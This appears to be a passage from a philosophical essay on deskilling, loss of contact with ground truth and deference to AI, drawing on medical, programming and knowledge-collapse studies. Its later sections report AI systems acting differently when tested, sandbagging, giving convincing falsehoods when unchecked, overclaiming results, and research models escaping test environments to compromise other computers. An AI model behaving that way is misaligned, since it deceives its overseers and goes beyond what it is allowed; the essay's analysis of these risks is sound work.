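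Whether such a trade is fair also depends on what the task means to the person. A shopkeeper who lets a chatbot write her letters to the tax office saves an evening a month. She knows what she wants from the tax office, can read each letter before sending it, and can go back to writing them herself. If she asks the chatbot to write an apology to her brother, the letter may be better than one she could write, but she has also left the program to work out what she is sorry for.

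Premise 1 is therefore too strong. The shopkeeper doesn't govern herself any less because she can't foresee how a tax inspector will react to each sentence. The premise is much more plausible if it covers only effects that matter a great deal to a person's plans or values. On this reading, Nora loses some autonomy even though GOV-1 is accurate and fair, and so does the doctor who is afraid to overrule NarxCare. Other people made the trade for them without their agreement. People whose values shift without their noticing are in a worse position, since they can't refuse or even regret a trade they don't know they have made.

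## How do people lose contact with ground truth?

Someone whose values have shifted may have nothing outside those values to compare them with. Mistaken beliefs about facts are usually easier to correct, because people can check them against the world. But this works only while people keep checking, and they have good reasons to stop when a tool does it for them.

Suppose an apple grower has spent years digging a small hole each morning and feeling how damp the soil is to decide whether to water her trees. Then she buys a program that estimates the dampness from satellite images. At first she uses both methods, and they nearly always agree. Digging takes an hour and the program takes seconds, so she soon digs only once a week, then once a month, then not at all. Ten years later she is no longer sure how damp soil ought to feel, and the man she has hired never learned. One dry summer the program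 shows damp soil although the leaves are curling. He checks a second program, which gives the same answer, but neither of them knows that it uses images from the same satellite.

The same thing can happen wherever people use a tool to learn about something they used to observe for themselves. They begin to act on its reports and stop observing because observing takes more effort. Without practice they lose the skill, and can then judge a report only by comparing it with other reports.

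The grower made no obvious mistake. Digging every day to check a program that was nearly always right would mostly have wasted her time. But she had checked it only during the first few years, so she had no evidence of how it would do in a summer with different weather.

She never understood the program, even when she was still digging, but she could correct it. This is more evidence that Premise 2 is too strong. She needed an independent way to check whether the program was right, and she lost that without anyone taking it from her.

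People can give up a skill without losing contact with ground truth. Cheesemakers who rely on a thermometer may no longer be able to judge the warmth of milk by hand, but they can easily check the thermometer, without any practice, by putting it in melting ice and seeing whether it reads 0°C. The risk is greater when the only independent way to check a technology is a skill that fades without practice.

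People worried about losing contact with ground truth long before computers. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) mentions Yeh Meng-te, a twelfth-century Chinese scholar who thought the spread of books had made scholars stop memorising texts and comparing copies, so that they repeated errors. Yeh also complained that people treated the printed editions as correct and let the old manuscripts disappear, so nobody could correct the errors. This was a real loss, but printing also gave far more people something to read, and hardly anyone would want to undo it.

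### Counting bridges

People can also measure something accurately and still lose track of what they need to know. One example Winner discusses is the official study of the bombing of North Vietnam, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, carried out in 1966. The planners had expected the bombing to disrupt supplies for the fighting in South Vietnam and break the North's will to continue. Intelligence staff counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks the bombs had knocked out, and Winner thinks they counted well. But the evaluators concluded that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South at its current level, and that it had strengthened popular support for the North's government by stirring up patriotic feeling.

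The damage reports could not show how the bombing affected the war in the South, because analysts assessed the two separately. Suppose that bombers destroy 20 bridges one month and 30 the next, while the supply convoys switch to ferries. Reported damage would rise by 50 percent, but the same amount of ammunition would arrive. The analysts therefore could not tell how much bombing would be enough, or whether any feasible amount would be.

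Nobody in this case had lost a skill or relied on a machine they could not explain. Officials could tell from a photograph whether a bridge was standing, but the will of an enemy population is always hard to observe, so they went by what they could count. The case therefore supports only the last step of the mechanism, in which people compare reports with other reports and feel well informed. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes restore contact with the facts by asking a question that the reports were not designed to answer.

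In this case the answer had little effect. The same evaluators recommended a barrier of new weapons and sensors across the zone between North and South Vietnam. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it eventually, and proposed to keep improving it. The bombing campaign continued until late 1968.

### When the checkers get worse

Many organisations that use automated decisions have people check a sample of those decisions. This keeps the organisation in touch with ground truth only if the checkers do this well, and their own figures may not show whether they do.

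Suppose a council uses a program to decide 10,000 housing benefit applications a year, and 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong. At first, experienced officials review 20 per cent of the decisions and spot 80 per cent of the errors in that sample. Some years later, those officials have retired, and their successors, who have never decided an application themselves, review 5 per cent of the decisions and spot half of the errors in that sample.

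| | Experienced reviewers | Later reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 200 |
| Decisions reviewed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors among those reviewed | 40 | 10 |
| Errors spotted | 32 | 5 |
| Reported error rate | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Errors nobody spots | 168 | 195 |

The program is as accurate as before, but its reported error rate has fallen by more than a third because the later reviewers miss more errors. The program could even get worse without anyone noticing. If 3 per cent of its decisions were wrong, the later reviewers would report about 1.5 per cent, which is still lower than the rate the experienced officials reported.

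The reported rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers spot, so reviewing fewer decisions doesn't lower it by itself. But with fewer reviews, fewer applicants get the mistakes in their cases corrected, and luck affects the figure more, since five errors could easily have been three or seven. Reviewers also get less practice, so they spot a smaller share of the errors, and this does lower the reported rate. A manager who sees it fall to 1.0 per cent may well decide that the program needs even less checking, which will make the next reviewers worse still.

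The council could test its reviewers by slipping in 50 decisions it knows are wrong. If they spot only 25, the error rate they report is probably about half the true rate. But somebody has to invent the wrong decisions, and reviewers may be better at spotting invented mistakes than the program's real ones.

Reviewers may also miss errors because they have already seen the system's answer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 per cent to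 about 45 per cent.

The researchers planted the errors, so this experiment can't show how often radiologists would meet a wrong suggestion at work. But it suggests that someone who sees the system's answer before forming an opinion is not a fully independent check on it. Experience helped, so the check could become weaker if people get less experience once they have the system.

### Colonoscopists on the days without AI

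In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The same doctors worked with the system on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the system arrived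 and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall was probably not due to chance, but it could have been small.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection rates. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the patients in the two periods differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection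 took. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. They also had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were using it less carefully, and they might recover quickly.

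The study also contains a real version of the council's problem. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used it and 22.4 per cent when they didn't. Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that the system helped, but the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overrated AI in this way, because they compared it with doctors who had already got used to its help. Their own figures can't settle this, since the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be chance once one allows for differences between the patients.

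A Norwegian study found no such harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
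|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level when adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors did better than at the start and three did worse.

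This is reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with a true rate after AI of roughly 23 to 31 per cent, and a fall to 23 would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of 17 months after the first. They would be expected to improve in that time anyway, so their unchanged performance could hide a small loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase, and one did only 14.

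The two studies may both be right. The doctors in Poland kept switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the researchers in Norway tested doctors after the AI had been removed for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear some time after the AI is removed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so the case for skill loss still depends largely on six months of data from four clinics.

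### Programmers who never learn in the first place

People who have had a skill for decades may keep it for some time without practice. But a tool can take over the work through which beginners would have learned it, as happened to the grower's assistant.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects learning in a randomised experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work fast, then took a quiz about Trio without AI. The group with access to AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

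The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which was probably good practice. Catching mistakes in AI-written code takes the same skill, so those who learned with AI ended up less able to check that code.

The AI users' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups. Those who had the assistant write or repair their code without trying to understand it scored below 40 per cent on average. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent or more. But each group had only two to seven members. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

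The experiment also lasted little more than an hour, so it can't show whether the programmers with AI would have caught up after a month of using Trio. The assistant, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with systems that do the work with fewer questions from the user, because some people seemed to learn from working out what to ask.

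In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers warned people more firmly, about a quarter still did. Those who did were paid volunteers in a study of learning, and they would not give up AI for an hour, so it is plausible that the grower would stop digging.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse at the end than those who hadn't. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the people who asked for help may have been those who found the puzzles hard.

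Some people apparently get better with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for competitions, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill. But among newer users who had reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a leading student competition, those who showed a larger shift towards AI use also tended to perform better without AI. Perhaps they used it to practise more, while others used it to avoid practising. The data can't show that AI caused the improvement, because anyone who had let their skills decline would have been unlikely to qualify for the contest. Go players have also improved by studying the moves of AI systems.

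*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly find people's unaided ability either unchanged or reduced after AI assistance, depending heavily on how they use it, and that nobody has shown such a reduction across society. That seems a fair reading. The experiments are small, and the best evidence is about people who skip learning a skill rather than people who forget one they had.

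### Can a whole society know less?

A grower who loses the feel for soil can ask a neighbour, but if all the neighbours use the same program, there may be nobody left to ask. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out when shared knowledge in general could be lost this way.

When developers train a language model on text from an earlier model, then train another on that model's output, and so on, rare facts and phrases disappear first, and eventually the output becomes nonsense. This is called model collapse. Peterson reproduces an example in which a small model is given a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, it continues the passage with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Peterson asks whether people could suffer a similar knowledge collapse, in which the range of things they know, or think worth knowing, keeps narrowing. Unlike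 a language model, people can choose their sources and may make an effort to find what others have neglected.

In his simulation, 25 people try to learn about a truth shaped like a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, each person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle only, or do nothing. A full-price sample is like a day in an archive, and an AI sample is like a two-paragraph summary. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their sample moves public knowledge to the truth, and they use past earnings to estimate which kind of sample is worth buying.

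Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where they match, to 1, where they have nothing in common. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as samples from the full distribution, 0.22 if they cost 20 per cent less, and 0.40 if they are half the price. Public knowledge loses the tails of the distribution even though each person makes a reasonable choice.

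Knowledge shrinks most when AI is very cheap, when it covers only a narrow part of the distribution of knowledge, and when people are slow to notice that rare knowledge has become valuable. The tails get thinner even without successive generations that each take what their parents knew to be all there is, but then the loss doesn't keep growing. If people quickly learn what rare knowledge is worth, they go back to the archive, which can offset a large price advantage for AI. The loss is also minimal if the AI samples leave out only the most extreme cases.

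The result therefore depends on how much AI leaves out. In the standard version of the model, an AI sample never comes from the outer part of the curve, which is about 40 per cent of it. That is too pessimistic for chatbots, which will discuss very obscure subjects if asked. But people have to know a subject exists before they can ask about it, and a generation that has read only summaries may not know that many such subjects exist.

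*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI advice can reduce what people contribute to general knowledge. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms, and assumes that the second is useless without the first. When a doctor works out a difficult diagnosis, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She is rewarded only for helping the patient, so she doesn't consider the benefit to medicine. AI advice about the patient makes her own effort less worthwhile, and when she stops making it, medicine loses her contribution.

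*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives a simplified model in which next year's general knowledge is this year's, minus what has gone out of date, plus what people's efforts add. Suppose a field has 100 units of knowledge, a tenth goes out of date each year, and people add 10 units a year, so the total stays at 100. If AI leads people to make half the effort, they add only 5 units a year, and the total shrinks towards 50, where the yearly loss is also 5.

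In the full model, general knowledge may keep falling, because people who have less of it can do less with what they learn about a particular case, and so make even less effort to learn. When knowledge is already scarce, it falls to zero if a 1 per cent cut in the reward for effort makes people reduce their effort by more than about 4 per cent. Even then, a field that starts with plenty of knowledge may keep it, but that field also collapses if AI advice is accurate enough. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, and beyond that point it makes them worse off in the long run.

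Nobody knows whether people react that strongly. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the model includes no measurement of this, and that professional duty or curiosity may keep people working on problems a machine could solve. People may also spend the time they save on other work that adds to general knowledge.

In the main version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, which is already false in some fields. Biologists, for example, now use AlphaFold2's predictions of protein shapes that no laboratory has measured. They also find that if AI contributes some knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, knowledge can still fall a long way, though not to zero.

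The best real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, since a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves no answer for the next person to find. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company records, where it would still exist but the public couldn't see it.

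Acemoglu and colleagues propose two remedies. In their model, better ways of sharing what people learn always help, because each person's effort then benefits more people. A government could also deliberately make AI advice less accurate, so that people still have a reason to learn. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, this would generally require a temporary ban on such advice, until general knowledge has risen above the level below which it tends to collapse, followed by a permanent limit on the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically impossible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient whose hospital gave her a worse diagnosis than it could have, so that doctors might know more in thirty years.

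*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back. If such a system updates too quickly, no way of training it reliably improves people's beliefs across different conditions. Systems that each learn from one area or topic do improve people's beliefs, and replacing them with a single general system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

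Another remedy leaves the AI as it is and changes what people do when it fails. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that although copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, it may leave a population no better off in a changing world, because the more people copy, the more of what they copy is out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Collins et al., 2026) adds to this model an AI system that tracks what people believe on average. Rogers's result still held with the AI, but not once people could learn for themselves whenever copying had failed. The grower would be doing this if she dug into the soil to check it when she saw the leaves curl. This works only if she sees them in time and still knows how damp the soil should feel.

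## What changes when the system knows more than any person?

The apple grower used a program to learn something she had once found out for herself with a spade. Some AI systems now produce answers that no person could have reached, however much they practised. Reviving an old skill won't help anyone check these answers, because nobody ever had the skill to find them. People can still check some of these answers, even though they couldn't have found them.

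A system is assisting if people themselves could have reached its results or can fully check them. It is surpassing if no person could have reached its results and people can check them only in part or not at all. A program that far outperforms any mathematician therefore still counts as assisting if a schoolchild can fully check its answers.

### From sums to schools

A calculator that adds up a shop's takings is clearly an assisting system, because the shopkeeper can redo the sum on paper if she doubts the total.

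Factoring a large number, which means finding smaller numbers that multiply to give it, is much harder than checking the result. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed colleagues that 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287 equals 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits. He is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the factors, but anyone can check them in an hour. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. No person could have done that by hand, but a patient person could check the answer in a few days, since it takes fewer than 16,000 single-digit multiplications plus many additions. If a neural network had proposed the factors, nobody would need to know how it found them, and the same is true of a proof that a computer can check.

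A protein structure predicted by AlphaFold2 comes with no such proof that it is correct. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which two of the network's developers shared, honoured work on protein design and structure prediction (Manyika, 2026, *Introductory Notes*). To test a prediction, biologists can grow crystals of the protein, pass X-rays through them and work out from the scattered rays where the atoms are. This can take months or years, and some proteins won't form usable crystals. Google DeepMind has published over 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories have measured. AlphaFold2 may therefore be an assisting system for a biologist with one protein and a year to study it, but it is a surpassing one for someone who wants to rely on all 200 million predictions.

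Advice is hardest to check when its results take decades to appear. Suppose an AI system recommends a new way of teaching four-year-olds because it will make them better off at forty. The Perry Preschool experiment shows how long checking this might take. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly chose which of 123 poor children would attend the preschool. Those who attended soon did better on IQ tests, but they had largely lost this lead after a few years of ordinary school, and anyone judging the programme then might well have called it a failure. At forty, however, they earned more than the others and had fewer arrests. The officials who approve the AI system's recommendation will have retired before anyone knows whether it worked. If the government applies it to every child at once, there will be no comparison group, and people may never know.

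The time available for checking matters as well as the method. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) defines a system as opaque when whoever has to decide cannot follow its steps from input to output soon enough.

Premise 1, that people must be able to foresee and correct the effects of the means they use, applies in all four cases if the effects matter enough. The other premises hold in only some cases.

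| What people can do | Example | Does correcting mistakes take understanding? (Premise 2) | Does nobody understand the tool? (Premise 3) | Does giving it up cost too much? (Premise 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the result themselves | A shop's takings | No, they can redo the sum | No | Rarely |
| Verify the result, but not find it | Factors of a 250-digit number | No, they can multiply | Only if a neural network finds them | Yes, for anyone who needs the factors |
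| Verify only the outcome | A predicted protein structure | Not once a laboratory has measured the protein | Yes | Often, since measuring is slow |
| Not verify even the outcome in time | Teaching meant to raise earnings at forty | Yes, unless they find some substitute for a test | Yes, if a neural network proposes it | Not so far |

Understanding matters most in the last case, because people have no way to test the advice instead. But Premise 4 is also weakest there. Governments have always made long-term policy without such systems, and a country that ignored the advice would not visibly fall behind, since nobody could yet tell whether the advice was good. People might still feel they had no choice if the system had been right about everything they could check.

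### Letting a better judge decide

Hardwig argued that it can be rational for someone who can't check an answer to accept it from a better judge. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further and asked what should happen to people's own reasons when they accept an authority. He was thinking mostly of governments, but one of his examples is two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should consider the reasons on each side. After the ruling, neither person may act on those reasons, or there would have been no point in asking. The ruling replaces their reasons instead of adding one more to weigh, which Raz called pre-emption. He thought an authority is normally legitimate if people act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by trying to follow those reasons themselves.

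Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose a patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing her doctor than by working out a diagnosis herself. Zagzebski argues that the doctor's belief should then replace her own reasons for and against the diagnosis. Zagzebski doesn't see this as giving up self-government, because the patient uses her own judgement to decide whom to believe.

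Arithmetic shows why deferring to the program is attractive. Take the doctor whose program judges 950 lumps in 1,000 correctly, and suppose that she would judge 800 correctly on her own. Suppose also that each lump is either harmless or dangerous, and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the program's. They will disagree about 230 lumps, and the program will be right in 190 of those cases. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen more or less at random, she will gain 20 correct answers and lose 95. She will then get 875 right, which is more than the 800 she would get alone but fewer than the 950 she would get by always deferring.

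The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects pre-emption, the view that an expert's word should replace a person's own reasons. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose word may be very strong evidence but should be weighed with everything else they know. She objects that people who have set aside their own reasons have no basis for resisting an expert who is badly wrong or means them harm. Larry Nassar, a doctor for the American women's gymnastics team, abused hundreds of girls and young women and told them it was medical treatment. Many of them felt that something was wrong, and that feeling was good evidence against what he told them. Lackey also points out that pre-emption gives little guidance when two authorities disagree.

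Her view fits the doctor's case too, if the doctor knows something that the program doesn't. Suppose that in 30 of the 230 disagreements the doctor has noticed a sign that the scan doesn't show, such as an old injury, and that she is right in 25 of them. If she overrules the program only in those 30 cases, the total rises from 950 to 970. So pre-emption is good advice only for people who have nothing to add, and people may not know whether they do.

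Raz did allow people to reject an authority's clear mistakes. He imagined someone adding about thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it must be wrong, and people can see this without redoing the sum, even though the error may be tiny. A total that is off by thousands may look normal. Rejecting clear mistakes is a sensible safeguard with an ordinary expert, but it is less useful with a system that knows more than any person. The system's worst mistakes may not be clear to anybody, and some of its best answers will look like clear mistakes because they contradict what everyone believed.

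### Can an AI system be an authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether machines can be epistemic authorities. On the usual view, an epistemic authority, meaning someone whose beliefs others should adopt, has beliefs and passes them on by telling people. It is doubtful that a language model does either. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) considers whether the concept could be broadened to include AI systems. Zagzebski's argument suggests that what matters is whether relying on an authority brings people closer to the truth. If so, it is hard to see why the authority must have beliefs.

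*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that accuracy alone cannot make an AI system a genuine expert, because expertise also takes understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. The paper is responding to the idea that people might have a duty to rely on a system because it predicts better than they do. A good human expert can usually explain an answer and recognise a case outside her field, and a high test score shows neither ability. But this doesn't tell the doctor what to do about the 230 disagreements, because she could do better by following her program even if it isn't an expert.

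In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues against Hauswald that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility and nobody can hold them accountable. Sailors rely on tide tables, which can't take responsibility either, but whoever compiled a table would have to answer for its errors, and anybody on the shore can check it against the tide. Accountability matters more when people can't check the information themselves. A doctor who lies to a patient may lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be honest even when the patient would never find out. Courts can fine the company that made a program, but only if someone discovers what went wrong.

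### How a novice could recognise superior knowledge

Raz's and Zagzebski's accounts both require people to be able to tell who the better judge is. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between laypeople having to use evidence to identify an authority and then being supposed to believe what it says on its authority. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, finds the same problem with what it calls AI "pseudoexperts", because people have to choose among them just as they do among human experts.

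The philosopher Alvin Goldman offered a partial solution. An astronomer predicts an eclipse using calculations that most people can't follow, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. If several such predictions come true, a novice has good evidence that the astronomer knows something the novice doesn't. Biologists came to trust AlphaFold2 in much the same way.

This method is slow when results take a long time to arrive. If a system passes a number of independent tests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. After thirty successes in a row, a system could still have an error rate of about 10 per cent. A system that forecasts unemployment every three months would need seven and a half years to make thirty forecasts. Thirty policies meant to help children when they reach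 forty could be tested at the same time, but the results would take more than thirty years to arrive, and developers would have replaced the tested system long before then.

In practice, people would probably judge the system by its answers to questions that can be checked sooner. Those answers give some evidence of competence, though forecasting next quarter's unemployment may have little in common with forecasting a child's life. They give much less evidence of honesty. Suppose one system always gives the best answer it can find, while another, equally capable, does so only when people can check and otherwise gives answers they will like. Both would score the same on every question people can check, so even a perfect score wouldn't show which system they had.

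A language model can learn to give convincing but false answers without anyone intending it. Developers often train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This training rewards right answers when people can tell them from wrong ones, but otherwise it rewards answers that sound right. Greater competence doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because a system that knows more can produce more convincing falsehoods.

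People can look for a human expert's motives, as the Kaiser could have done with Moltke. They can also ask whether an AI adviser's developer earns money from what it recommends, but the tendencies a system picked up in training are harder to discover. Tests may not reveal them if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility and on deliberate underperformance.

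Outsiders also have to trust the companies that run the tests. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about the leading systems are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had got out of their testing environments and compromised other organisations' computers. Holz credits them for reporting it, but nobody outside the companies could have discovered or confirmed what had happened. A novice may therefore need to establish whether the developer is honest, as well as whether the system is.

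### Is the time for understanding AI running out?

Premise 3 is that tools are reaching the point where nobody understands them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think this is happening quickly. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, they warned that people are running out of time to keep AI intelligible. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they don't expect anyone to understand every line of code or every parameter, but they want people to understand enough to oversee these systems. They think even partial understanding can help people catch some risks before they become too entrenched to undo.

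One form of the problem has been called operational opacity. As AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, people can still see how well the resulting systems perform but find it harder to explain why. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, communicate with one another in ways that people can't follow. A crude early example is Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where some agents stopped using English. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* mentions this example but calls the site much closer to AI slop than to AI science.

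The third form is an imbalance between people and machines. An agent that helps someone every day for years may build a detailed model of that person's preferences, fears and need to belong, while the person understands the agent less and less. This adds to the doctor's problem, since a system that models what she finds convincing is harder for her to judge. Horvitz and West also fear that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", much as the apple grower lost interest in digging.

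Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, comes closer than an editorial can to measuring how far the change has gone. It found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and humans remained involved even though AI had taken over some of the work. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. If so, operational opacity was far from complete at one leading company.

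But people can steer a change without understanding it. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes how the bottleneck in her team's work moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes a month and people have a hand in 8,800 of them. If AI triples the number of changes and the share stays at 88 per cent, the same people will have a hand in 26,400, and the share won't reflect that they have only a third of the time for each.

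The 88 per cent figure also concerns code, which was never the main obstacle to explaining such systems, as Lillicrap and Kording showed with a short program. Gemini's outputs would be about as hard to explain if people had written all of its code by hand. The figure does suggest that people still know a good deal about how such systems come into being. In Amodei's comparison with gardening, they still choose the species and build the trellis.

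People may not be the ones developing AI for much longer, though the evidence is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The paper's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is another reason to check models' honesty separately.

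Evidence from the following month points the other way. The evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding: AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, though the true speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for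 faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless things changed fast or he was counting help that doesn't speed up the whole process.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers think full automation is coming and could leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others see AI as a fairly ordinary addition to the tools researchers already use.

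Premise 3 is therefore true of what trained networks do, though not yet of how people make them, and it covers more of life as people use these networks for more tasks. If AI systems also came to choose the design, the data and the training procedure, people would lose the part of the explanation that the networks' makers can still give. This would be a new loss even for users who never understood any of it, because they could no longer turn to someone who did.

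### Haven't instruments always outdone people?

A sceptic could say that this is nothing new. People have relied for centuries on instruments, such as telescopes, that do what no human can. They have also used instruments that nobody could follow in detail. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which draw large quantities of random numbers, even though some were inscrutable in practice. Humphreys saw decades ago that neural networks would raise similar questions. On this view, an inscrutable network can be as useful as an inscrutable simulation, and people should simply test it.

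The history of the telescope gives this reply some support. When Galileo reported in 1610 that Jupiter had moons, some scholars suspected that his instrument produced them. The following year in Rome, guests used his telescope to read an inscription on a building across the city, and anyone who doubted the reading could walk over and check. Because the telescope was reliable on things they could check, they had some reason to trust it on Jupiter's moons. The blind test of AlphaFold2 gave biologists the same kind of reason to trust its other predictions.

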